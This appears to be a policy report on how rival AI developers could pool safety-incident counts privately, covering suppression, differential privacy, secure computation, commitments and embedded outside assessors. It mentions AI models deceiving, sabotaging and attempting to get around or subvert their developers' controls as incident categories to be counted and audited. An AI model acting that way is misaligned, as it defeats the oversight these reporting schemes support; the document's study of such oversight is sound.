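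An office can suppress, or leave out, a cell that covers too few firms. Suppose the 17 incidents are 9 cases of unauthorized access, 6 of deception and 2 of sabotage, and both sabotage cases happened at one developer. If the pool hides only the 2, anyone can recover it by subtracting 9 and 6 from 17. The pool would have to hide a second category too, and readers would still know the sum of the two hidden numbers.

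*What is Aggregate?* shows the same weakness in a simplified census table. The table hides the number of Black women on a block but shows three women in total and three white women, so the hidden number must be zero. For the three men on the block, the table gives a median age of 30 and a mean of 34. Only 31 of the 317,750 possible sets of ages fit those two figures.

Suppression can also distort published statistics. Statistical agencies and researchers often leave out cells with few observations, but in *Protecting privacy when disclosing statistics based on small samples*, Chetty and Friedman found that their own noise-adding method had less bias and less privacy loss than suppression. If a pool hid its total whenever fewer than three developers had incidents, it would publish mainly its bad quarters and make the industry look more dangerous than it was.

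**Rounding.** If the pool rounds to the nearest five, it publishes 15 instead of 17. Five colluding developers would then learn only that C had between 3 and 7 incidents. F's arrival would not change the published total, because 15 and 17 both round to 15. But if the other five had 12 incidents, F's 2 would move the published total from 10 to 15, and everyone would know that F had at least one. Rounding also hides large changes when the numbers are small. A regulator could not see a rise from 13 incidents to 17, an increase of almost a third.

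The pool could publish a band instead of an exact total, for example 10 to 19. With that band, five colluding developers would learn that C had no more than 9 incidents, which protects C better than rounding does. But the total could almost double, from 10 to 19, without changing the published band. Bands also lose much of their value when exact totals appear beside them, as they did in the 25-firm study.

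A combination of these defenses can still fail if people can ask many questions. Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak, added random errors to its answers, rounded them and suppressed small counts. It was meant to let analysts ask unlimited questions about a sensitive database. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked it during a bounty program, using data on 827 loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' ID numbers and tried to learn which loans had a particular status. For each of four groups of 73 to 142 loans, they asked 3,500 questions about different subsets and used a linear program to find the statuses that best fit the answers. They recovered every status in all four groups. Aircloak said it had since fixed the flaw.

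The developers could avoid this particular attack by agreeing to publish a short list of figures and refusing all other questions. That would make the pool less useful, because each new question from a regulator would have to be checked against everything already published.

### Incidents the public already knows about

Disclosure rules generally consider what a reader could learn from the tables, but readers can also learn about incidents elsewhere. AI developers disclose some in reports, such as OpenAI's six misalignment reports, and in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and behavior. Journalists uncover others. Dekker and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume attackers have no such outside knowledge.

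Suppose press reports and system cards have already disclosed five of C's incidents and three of E's. The number of combinations that fit a total of 17 then drops from 26,334 to 2,002, and A, knowing its own count is 3, can narrow them to 210. A total of 8 would have shown that C and E had no other incidents and that the other four developers had none. In practice, readers would be less certain, because a public report might describe an event that fell outside the quarter or did not meet the pool's definition of an incident.

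Developers may also choose to reveal their counts. B has a good reason to announce that it had no incidents, and D might then announce its 1 incident and F its 2 to avoid suspicion. That would leave 14 incidents among A, C and E. If A and E also announced theirs, anyone could work out that C had 7, even though C had kept its count secret and the computation had worked correctly. The developers could agree not to publish their own counts, but that would make them less open than they are now, and the agreement could not override laws that require disclosure.

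## Differential privacy and the noise it adds among few firms

Rounding, suppression and minimum group sizes all depend on guessing what readers already know. Differential privacy does not, because it adds random noise that protects each contributor even from a reader who knows all the others' data. According to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006, and the guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows exactly how the system works. The noise makes the statistics less accurate, especially when there are few contributors.

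### What epsilon measures

Bun, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one contributor's record, such as the six developers' real counts and the same counts with C's 7 changed to 0. A procedure A that publishes a partly random result is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

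P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, any result must be nearly as likely with one version of C's count as with the other. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two likelihoods can differ. At an epsilon of 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version as with the other. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and the calculations below set it to zero.

*Allier protection de données personnelles et open data* (Desfontaines, 2022) explains epsilon as a change in betting odds. Suppose a rival thinks C is equally likely to have had no incidents or 10. After seeing the published figure, the rival can be at most 52% sure of either answer if epsilon is 0.1, 73% sure if it is 1, and 99.3% sure if it is 5.

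Survey researchers used noise to protect privacy long before anyone defined epsilon. In randomized response, a method from 1965, a person facing a sensitive yes/no question flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip. The answer is true three times out of four, and nobody can be sure that a particular yes is genuine. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives this method's epsilon as log 3, or about 1.1, and notes that this was enough protection for the method to gain trust.

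### How much noise the guarantee takes

A pool can meet the definition by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

f(x) = (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b)

The scale, b, sets how widely the noise spreads. The right scale depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one contributor's record can change the true result. The argument has four steps:

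1. Let the true total be t with C's real count and t′ with some other count. By the definition of sensitivity, t and t′ are at most Δ apart.
2. The likelihood of publishing a particular number r is f(r − t) in the first case and f(r − t′) in the second. Dividing one by the other gives e^((|r − t′| − |r − t|)/b).
3. The distances from r to t and from r to t′ cannot differ by more than the distance between t and t′, so this ratio is at most e^(Δ/b).
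4. Setting b = Δ/ε turns that limit into e^ε, as the definition requires.

The noise exceeds x in either direction with probability e^(−x/b), which falls to 5% when x is b × ln 20, or about 3b. The published figure will therefore be within about 3Δ/ε of the truth 95% of the time.

For the six developers, the amount of noise depends on what the pool is meant to hide. If it is meant to hide only whether any single incident is in the data, the sensitivity is 1, because one incident changes the total by 1. At an epsilon of 1, the noise scale is also 1, and the pool publishes 17 plus or minus 3.

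To hide a developer's whole count, the pool must first cap it, since otherwise one developer could change the total by any amount. With a cap of 10 incidents per developer, the sensitivity is 10 and the pool publishes 17 plus or minus 30, which is too noisy to be useful. About 9% of the time, the noise would push the published total below zero. If the true total doubled from 17 to 34 in the next quarter, the published total would still fall about one time in six.

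The noise stays the same size however many developers contribute, so it would be a smaller share of a larger group's total. The average count per developer is 17/6, or about 2.8. An error of 30 would be 10% of a total of 300, which would take 106 developers with the same average.

Clark (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, found the same pattern with a statistic similar to those AI regulators want. Firms report what fraction of their computers have the latest security patch, and a trusted agent publishes the average. With 100 firms, an epsilon of 1 and a true average of 0.5, the published average has a 95% chance of falling between 0.47 and 0.53, which is accurate enough for most purposes. With 10 firms, the noise is 10 times larger, and Clark calls the result "essentially useless".

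Both guarantees for the six developers have an epsilon of 1, but noise of plus or minus 3 barely protects a whole firm. If the other five developers shared their counts, which add up to 10, they could estimate C's count as 7 plus or minus 3. For a difference of 10 incidents, that much noise gives an epsilon of 10, so a result could be 22,026 times as likely under one value of C's count as under another.

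Software designers must also choose which unit to protect. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* proposes protecting everything a user has contributed, whereas two earlier systems it describes, PINQ and Flex, protect individual records. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) criticizes the common practice of presenting differential privacy as one standard guarantee whatever unit it protects. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy. A developer's lawyers should therefore ask for the unit of protection as well as the epsilon.

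### Lower caps, larger epsilons and simpler questions

With a cap of 5, the error at an epsilon of 1 falls to plus or minus 15. But C's 7 then counts as 5, so the noise is centered on 15 instead of 17. The bias gets worse in bad quarters, when the figure matters most. If C had 40 incidents, the pool would still count 5. The developers also have to choose the cap before anyone sees the counts, because a cap of 7 chosen to fit C would reveal the highest count.

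*Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) describes this dilemma in US business statistics, where a single large retailer or hospital can account for most of the jobs in a rural area. AI usage is just as uneven. If C has 800 million of the industry's 925 million users, a cap of 800 million would count everyone but give an error of plus or minus 2.4 billion. Lowering the cap to 100 million would reduce the error to plus or minus 300 million, but it would also shrink the counted total to 225 million.

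The table shows how a larger epsilon affects the total with a cap of 10. The last column shows how often five colluding developers could correctly guess whether the sixth had 0 incidents or 10, if both were equally likely at the start. A blind guess would be right 50% of the time.

| Epsilon | Error in the total (95%) | Colluders guess correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±60 | 61% |
| 1 | ±30 | 70% |
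| 2 | ±15 | 82% |
| 5 | ±6 | 96% |
| 10 | ±3 | 99.7% |

An epsilon of 5 gives a total of 17 plus or minus 6, which a regulator could use, but colluders could almost always tell a very good quarter from a very bad one. Smaller differences would be much harder for them to detect, because the Laplace guarantee weakens in proportion to the gap between two possible counts. At this epsilon, no result is more than 1.65 times as likely if C had 7 incidents as if it had 6. Five colluders who saw a total of 17 would estimate C's count as 7 plus or minus 6.

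Cyffers argues that a large epsilon can sound worse than it is. Suppose an app asks each user for a favorite among 3,790 emoji and returns the true choice 75% of the time. A yes/no question answered truthfully at the same rate has an epsilon of only 1.1, but the emoji question has an epsilon of 9.3, because each wrong emoji is so unlikely to be returned. The argument is sound, but it is less reassuring for six developers. If each reported a count from 0 to 10 this way, only 11 answers would be possible, and at an epsilon of 5 a developer would report its true count 94% of the time.

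**Yes/no questions.** A count of developers has a sensitivity of 1, because no developer, whatever its size, can change it by more than 1. Clark recommends yes/no questions, such as whether a firm has patched more than half of its systems. At an epsilon of 1, the number of the six developers with at least one incident would be published as 5 plus or minus 3, compared with plus or minus 30 before, and no cap is necessary. But that is still a lot of noise for an answer that can only be between 0 and 6. If the pool rounded the noisy figure to a whole number, it would publish the correct 5 about 39% of the time and be within one of it about 78% of the time.

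Adding categories removes this advantage. Clark warns that with 10 firms split into more than a few groups, the noise would make the results useless, and a histogram of six developers would be worse. If only one developer is in the top range, noise could easily turn that 1 into a 0 or a 2.

### How repeated figures use up the privacy budget

An attacker can learn more from each published figure, and epsilon measures the combined effect. If one release has an epsilon of ε₁ and a second release about the same contributors has ε₂, the two together have an epsilon of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This property, called composition, lets designers treat epsilon as a budget by setting a limit for all releases together and dividing it among them.

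For example, if the pool published a total each quarter at an epsilon of 1, the epsilon for the year would be 4. To keep the year's epsilon within 1, the pool would have to publish each total at 0.25, with an error of plus or minus 120.

Publishing once a year helps only to a limited extent because it raises the sensitivity to 40. A developer that can have up to 10 incidents in a quarter can have up to 40 in a year. If every quarter were like the first, the published yearly total would be 68 plus or minus 120 at an epsilon of 1. Relative to the total, that error is as large as for one quarterly figure. The yearly figure would still have half the typical error of the sum of four quarterly totals released within the same budget.

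Whether privacy loss adds up across quarters depends on what the developers consider secret. If C cares only about hiding each quarter's count, epsilon stays at 1 because each count enters only one release. But C may be more worried about revealing a lasting trait, such as how many incidents it usually has. If the other five developers pooled their counts for five years, the noise in the 20 quarterly totals would largely cancel out, and they could estimate C's average count to within about 6. The same averaging would let the regulator estimate the industry's average quarterly total to within about 6.

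The 161 numbers that SCRAM released about 25 firms show how quickly a privacy budget can run out. Some of those numbers would not have needed a share of the budget, because any further calculation on a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee, a property called post-processing. The 22 average ratings, for example, could be calculated from the 88 counts of how many firms gave each rating, without using any more of the budget. A firm that changes its rating for one control moves two counts by 1 each, so across 22 controls it can change the table by 44 in all. If the pool used a whole budget of 1 on the 88 counts and published nothing else, each count would have an error of plus or minus 132 firms, in a group of 25.

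A developer could also ask for a release to stop after a fixed number of years. The pool would then have to choose between using its privacy budget sooner to get clearer figures and making it last.

### Noise added once or by every firm

The calculations so far assume central noise, meaning a single random number added to the true total. A secure computation can add this number without revealing the true total to anyone. In an enclave, the program can draw the noise itself, publish the noisy total and erase everything else. It must draw the noise only once for each set of counts, because if the cloud company could rerun the program 100 times on the same inputs, averaging the results would cut the error from 30 to about 3.

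In MPC, the operators must not know the noise, because anyone who knew it could subtract it. Each of three operators can add the full amount of noise, so that two who colluded still could not remove the third's. The error then rises from 30 to about 50. To avoid this increase, the operators can each supply random digits, which the protocol combines and turns into Laplace noise without revealing it. This takes more computing than a plain sum, but would be trivial for one figure a quarter.

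In *Achieving Differential Privacy in Secure Multiparty Data Aggregation Protocols on Star Networks*, Bindschaedler, Rane and colleagues study a similar arrangement, in which participants who do not trust one another connect to a single aggregator. The aggregator must not learn any participant's contribution, and the final result must be differentially private.

With local noise, each developer randomizes its own answer before anyone else sees it, as in the coin-flipping survey. Suppose the question is again whether a developer had at least one incident. At an epsilon of 1, each developer gives its true answer with 73% probability and the opposite answer with 27% probability. The regulator counts the yeses, subtracts the 1.6 it would expect if all six true answers were no, and divides by 0.46 to correct for the randomness. Four yeses give an estimate of 5.2 developers. If one developer's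 coin had landed differently and produced a fifth yes, the estimate would be 7.3, which is more than the number of developers.

| Where the noise goes in | Standard deviation of the yes/no count |
|---|---|
| Once, inside MPC or an enclave | 1.41 |
| At each of the six developers | 2.35 |

The standard deviation measures typical error. If every answer from 0 to 6 were equally likely, always guessing 3 without looking at the data would give a typical error of 2. Local noise is therefore worse than having no data, while central noise is somewhat better. For the total number of incidents with a cap of 10, adding Laplace noise at each developer rather than centrally would raise the error from 30 to about 70.

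*Pure Differential Privacy from Secure Intermediaries* (2021) notes that the error in a count must rise with √n/ε when each of n users adds noise locally, while central noise allows an error of about 1/ε for any n. With a million users, the gap is roughly a thousandfold. With six developers, it is less than a factor of two for the yes/no count, so they would gain less than a large phone network does from adding the noise securely. A clear advantage of local noise for them is that a developer never shares its real answer, so the MPC operators could not learn it even if they all colluded.

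Combining secure summing with noise has worked well for larger groups. Brannvall, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis*, tested the combination on four public datasets and report a much better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Their proposal is meant for several Swedish health regions, each holding many patients' records. A region with few patients might expose someone by publishing its own result, but it can safely contribute to a large combined one. In a pool of six AI developers, the developers themselves need protection, and there is no larger group to mask each one's contribution.

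### Two methods for small groups

In a thesis, Magrefty used SCRAM's totals to expose information about its participants. Magrefty also found existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets and proposed two new ones.

The first, integer-binary randomized response, turns a whole number into yes/no questions and randomizes the answers. On SCRAM's four-step rating scale, for example, a firm could answer whether its rating for a safeguard was at least 2, whether it was at least 3, and whether it was 4. A simple version would still be very noisy for six developers. If the three answers shared an epsilon of 1, each would be true only 58% of the time, and the estimated number of yeses to each question would have a standard deviation of about 7, more than the number of developers. Giving each question its own epsilon of 1 would reduce the standard deviation to 2.35 but raise the total epsilon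 to 3.

The second method, clustering-based output perturbation, groups similar values into clusters and publishes a summary of each. This hides the individual values while keeping their rough size and spread. Suppose the pool sorted the six incident counts into pairs and published each pair's average: 0.5 for B and D, 2.5 for F and A, and 5.5 for E and C. A regulator could see that one pair had most of the incidents, and could still calculate the correct total of 17. But E, knowing its own count of 4, could double 5.5 and subtract 4 to get C's 7. Larger clusters or additional noise would make this harder, though six developers can form only two clusters of three.

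Magrefty's guarantees draw on differential privacy and predicate singling out. In predicate singling out, an attacker uses published results to write a description that fits exactly one record, and succeeds more often than chance would allow. Among the six developers, "had more than six incidents" fits only C. Protecting against singling out can allow more detailed results than strictly limiting every contributor's influence, which suits a regulator interested in patterns. But it addresses a narrower danger, since a rival might learn a lot about C without finding a description that fits only C.

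Magrefty concludes that the two methods balance privacy with usefulness and that private computation on small datasets is feasible. The arithmetic above suggests that for six developers this balance would require a fairly large epsilon or a weaker guarantee. Two years before Magrefty, Pence chose a weaker guarantee for SCRAM. His method, "deniable privacy", applies to counts, and he judged that it struck the right balance between accuracy and privacy for that platform.

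### Whether differential privacy is the wrong tool

Some specialists in differential privacy would advise the six developers against using it. In *Is differential privacy the right fit for your problem?*, Desfontaines suggests asking whether a small change in the data could lead to a completely different decision. Statistics about more than 100 people usually pass this test. With fewer than 10, one person can change the answer a great deal, and so can the noise needed to hide that person, so he thinks differential privacy will often be a poor fit. His employer at the time, Tumult Labs, helped clients use differential privacy, so he had no commercial reason to overstate its limits.

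Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy, in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*, go further and call the method poorly suited to industry-wide statistics from companies' confidential data. One of their reasons applies to groups of any size. An average at the very bottom or top of its range, like a total of zero incidents, reveals every firm's value, a problem they call the "binomial pathology". In his earlier paper, Clark shows that noise hardly helps. If 100 firms had an average patching rate of zero, readers of the noisy figure would still know that the average was probably below 3%.

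Differential privacy does not protect developers from harm caused by the published total itself. Clark compares this to a study linking smoking to cancer, which may raise a smoker's insurance premiums whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, a high incident total could damage all six developers' reputations even if the noise perfectly hid each one's share. Hiding individual shares may therefore not be enough to reassure developers who volunteer their data.

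Clark mainly objects to the assumption that an attacker knows every count but one. He suggests basing the noise instead on what a realistic attacker could learn and how much harm that would do. This seems reasonable for 100 firms, since few people could know 99 of their answers. It is riskier for six AI developers, because staff move between them and their incidents appear in the press.

Cyffers defends differential privacy by pointing to the failures of the alternatives. After a Massachusetts governor assured the public that releasing anonymous health records was safe, the researcher Latanya Sweeney picked out his record and sent it to him. The usual alternative, k-anonymity, makes each person's record look the same as several others, but releasing two k-anonymous versions of the same data can identify people exactly. Cyffers argues that epsilon is hard to choose because privacy risks are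 hard to judge in context, a problem every rigorous method faces. She asks supporters of any alternative to express it in terms of differential privacy or explain why they cannot.

Desfontaines makes a related point about methods that supporters call safe even though they are not differentially private. If a method fails the definition for every epsilon, then for any factor, however large, some result is more than that many times likelier under one dataset than under another that differs in one person. Publishing the exact total is a simple example. Once the other five developers know that their own counts add up to 10, a total of 17 is certain if C had 7 incidents and impossible otherwise.

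Another response is to change what the guarantee protects. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*. The QCEW is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly census of jobs and wages, and one co-author is a researcher from the bureau. They argue that methods designed for people give poor results for businesses, whose sizes vary enormously and whose largest members often determine the total. Their alternative hides each firm's value within a range around the true one instead of hiding everything up to a cap. They recommend setting the range on a square-root scale, which gives small firms more uncertainty in percentage terms and large firms more in absolute terms.

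For example, suppose the range is one unit on either side of the square root. An incident count of 7 would be hard to distinguish from anything between 3 and 13. With usage measured in millions of users, C's 800 million could be anything from 744 million to 857 million, and B's 2 million anything from 0.2 million to 5.8 million. The total would need far less noise than a cap of 800 million requires. Everyone would still know that C was by far the largest, so this would suit the developers only if C did not mind that.

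In practice the two positions differ less than they seem to. Clark would still add Laplace noise to a figure from a few firms, and any such noise has an epsilon once the pool sets a cap. If the six developers decided that an error of plus or minus 6 protected them well enough, they would be using an epsilon of 5, even if they didn't call it that. Cyffers's approach would let them add up the epsilon over four such releases a year, for a total of 20. Clark admits that a pragmatic assessment gives no way to track this total, and that such assessments are "fraught with failure".

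Both approaches require the pool to disclose how much noise it added. Without that information, a rival who saw a published total of 21 might subtract the other five counts and announce that C had 11 incidents. C could refute this only by publishing its true count of 7, which it had wanted to hide.

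## Checking that the inputs are true and comparable

The methods that hide C's count of 7 would also hide a false count. If C enters 1, the pool publishes 11, which looks as plausible as 17. Someone who sees just the total can detect the false count only if the total is lower than the number of incidents already public. If the press has covered five of C's incidents and three of E's, a total of 11 is still above the eight known incidents, so the false count goes undetected.

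### Honest counts that don't add up

Developers can produce a misleading total without lying, for example if A, C and E count every attempt by a model to get around its controls while B, D and F leave out attempts made during safety tests.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts outside tests | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| All attempts | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 29 |
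| What each developer enters | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 17 |

The total should be 7 or 29, depending on what the regulator wants to know, and 17 is wrong in both cases. If F switched to the broader definition the next quarter, the total would rise to 21 even if nothing else changed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make standardized risk claims that others could cleanly verify. Even SCRAM's study of 25 firms, which had a clear threshold of $5,000 in losses, was not fully consistent, because one of the ranges Reynolds and colleagues used to sort losses ran from $1,000 to $5,000, which their own rule excluded.

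Several developers may also count the same event. Suppose one attacker uses the same trick to get hacking help from models at A, C and E. Each developer correctly records an incident, so the total of 17 covers only 15 separate events. A regulator would want the first figure to measure how often safeguards failed and the second to measure how many attacks took place.

### Proofs that a number is possible

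*Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs* acknowledges that no protocol can stop a participant from entering a false number. A protocol can reject impossible numbers, though, and a total computed in secret needs that check. If the servers work modulo 1,009, F could enter 994, which is equivalent to −15. The other five counts add up to 15, so the pool would publish a total of zero. The servers would not detect this because they hold only random-looking shares.

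To prevent this, each developer can enter its count in binary, so C enters 7 as 0111. The servers check that each digit x is 0 or 1 by testing whether x × (1 − x) equals zero, without learning x. Four binary digits can represent only 0 to 15. To enforce a cap of 10, each developer also enters 10 minus its count, and the servers check that the two numbers add up to 10. C's second number is 3, or 0011. A count of 12 would need a second number of −2, which four binary digits cannot represent.

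This makes 48 digits to check for six developers. The servers can combine the checks by multiplying each result by a random weight and revealing only the sum, which is zero if all the digits are valid. They draw the weights after the developers have submitted their digits, so a dishonest developer cannot choose two bad digits that cancel each other. The chance of invalid digits passing by luck is about one divided by the modulus, which is negligible for the large primes that real systems use.

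Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, shifts most of this work to the contributor. The contributor attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the number meets the rule and reveals nothing else. The proof works in four steps:

1. Checking the rule takes some number of multiplications, M. The contributor draws one curve, f, through the first factor of each multiplication and another, g, through the second.
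2. The contributor multiplies the curves to get h = f × g, and sends the servers shares of h along with shares of its number.
3. The servers pick a random point r and check whether f(r) × g(r) = h(r), without learning the curves.
4. If the contributor lied about any multiplication, the two sides can agree at no more than 2M points, so a random point almost always exposes the lie.

Mozilla tested Prio in its Firefox browser, and Apple and Google used it for statistics from COVID-19 exposure apps. A newer version, Prio3, is part of a draft internet standard. The design greatly reduces communication when millions of phones contribute. With six developers, the slower method would also finish in seconds.

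These proofs would catch a typing error that turned 7 into 70, so they would partly replace the data cleaning that SCRAM's researchers could not do. They would not catch C's reported count of 1, because 1 is a possible count.

Tests that draw on outside facts can do a little better. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that an auditor could search for patterns that point to fraud and learn only the results. For example, the protocol could limit understatement by comparing each developer's hidden count with the number of its incidents already public. C's entry of 1 would fail because the press has reported five, but C could enter 5 and pass, which would make the total 15.

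### Commitments that an auditor can open later

A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. C picks a long random number, hashes it together with its count of 7, then signs and publishes the hash. C cannot later find a different count that produces the same hash. Without the random number, a rival could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found a match.

A version that cryptographers call a Pedersen commitment also ties the hidden counts to the published total. Each developer publishes g^x × h^r modulo a large prime, where x is its count, r is its random number, and g and h are fixed public numbers. Multiplying the six commitments adds the exponents:

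g^(3+0+7+1+4+2) × h^(r₁+…+r₆) = g^17 × h^R

The MPC servers add up the random numbers as well as the counts, and publish both totals, 17 and R. Anyone can then check that these totals match the six commitments. If C had committed to 7 but entered 1, the check would fail.

If C commits to 1 and enters 1, every check passes until someone compares the 1 with C's records. C should therefore also commit to its records by publishing a daily fingerprint of its incident log. It could not then delete six incidents just before an audit without being detected, but it could still choose never to log them.

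An inspector could open one randomly chosen developer's commitment each quarter and announce only whether the count matched the records. If C lied every quarter, it would have a 52% chance of being audited at least once within a year. With two audits a quarter, the chance would be 80%.

### One classifier for every log

Running the same classifier over all six developers' raw logs in an enclave would solve the problem of definitions. In the example above, it would find either 7 or 29 incidents, depending on the rule the developers chose. But it could count only incidents that appear in the logs. If C monitors the models that serve its customers but not the agents its researchers use internally, the classifier would miss every incident among those agents.

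The program could measure this gap by comparing the computing hours each log covers with the hours on that developer's cloud bills. If C's log covered 600 of every 1,000 hours, a reader would know that its 7 incidents came from 60% of its activity. C would have to supply genuine bills, but a cloud company that is not a rival could sign them.

### Finding duplicates

Private set intersection lets developers find entries that appear on more than one list without showing one another their lists. A common version works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Suppose A and C both recorded an attacker's account name, which a public function turns into the number 2. They keep only remainders after dividing by 23.

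1. A raises the 2 to its secret power, 3, and sends C the result, 8.
2. C raises the 2 to its own secret power, 5, and sends A the result, 9.
3. C raises the 8 to the power 5, and A raises the 9 to the power 3. Both get 16, so they know that they have a match.

If only A had recorded an account, and the function turned it into 3, the account would end up as 12 and match nothing. In practice the modulus has hundreds of digits, so neither side can work out the other's secret power or read its names.

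With six developers, each firm would apply its own secret power to every entry and shuffle the list. The final list would have 17 masked entries, 15 of them distinct. Comparing the firms in pairs would be less reliable, because the attack shared by A, C and E would appear as three overlaps (A with C, A with E, and C with E). Subtracting all three from 17 would give 14, so the firms would have to add 1 back for the attack that all three had seen.

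The entries must match exactly, so developers would need a common way to identify an event, such as a case number that the first developer to detect an attack sends to the others. A dishonest developer could add guesses to its list to see whether a rival had recorded the same attacker. Requiring every entry to come from a log the developer had already committed to would make this harder.

### What embedded inspectors may do

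None of these tools can show that C really had 7 incidents. Someone has to check the number against what happened inside the company. In late 2026, two developers began giving outsiders some of the access they would need to do that.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. The six METR employees have company equipment, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»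 з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company's examples, which are customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly dispute a redaction if it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

An incident count fits none of those examples, so METR could probably certify one, but the announced terms do not require it to. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in September 2026, when he called on every frontier company to admit outside evaluators who would verify its safety commitments and "report incidents" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

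OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, 2026, the company named four assessors, each with its own subject, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Obstacle to certifying a company-wide count |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, including during internal use | Covers one kind of incident |
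| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work comes closest to checking an incident count. One of the four claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), which amounts to a count of zero. METR's assignment is relevant to whether the logs are complete, because it covers failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

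Access to employees is a weak point. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on a preapproved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An inspector looking for incidents missing from the log would want access to both the employees and the messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December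 4 that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

METR has already shown that an inspector can correct a developer's public figure. Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

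METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check most of METR's reasoning about the acceleration. Such redaction would matter less for an incident count, because a certificate needs only a verdict and the evidence would have to stay secret anyway. But the public would still have to trust the inspector. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

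### Whether inspectors make the cryptography unnecessary

An inspector who can see C's logs already knows about the 7 incidents. If the same organization had inspectors at all six developers, it could apply one definition, remove duplicates and add up the counts in a spreadsheet. It would not need MPC, just as a government office that already holds every report does not need it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent. For this joint assessment of misalignment risks, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

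The argument for keeping the cryptography is that one organization holding six firms' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key giving access to public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending.

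Each developer could instead have a different inspector, who would check and sign its count. Anthropic, for example, also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. The MPC servers would accept only signed counts, and no inspector would know more than one of the six numbers. This seems the better arrangement for rivals, though the inspectors would have to agree on what counts as an incident. If their definitions differed, the signed counts would have the same problem as the 7, 17 and 29. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has similarly said that inconsistent methods make the results of AI model evaluations hard to compare.

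### Reasons to report honestly

Pooling weakens the usual motive for understating a count, because nobody sees C's number, but lying can still give C an advantage over its rivals. If C enters 1 and sees a total of 11, it can replace the 1 with its real 7 and learn that the true total is 17, while the other five would believe it is 11. Such lying matters more for data that helps firms defend themselves, such as how many developers have seen a particular attack. A developer that always entered zero would learn from its rivals and contribute nothing. The checks in *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs* stop a participant with nothing to report from posing as a contributor, but they cannot stop one that has seen an attack from entering zero. The pool could discourage this by giving detailed results only to developers that had passed their most recent audit.

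A developer can also keep its count low by not looking for incidents. When OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026, it was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such a process should help a company find more incidents. If regulators punished high counts, the easiest way to avoid punishment would be to have no such process.

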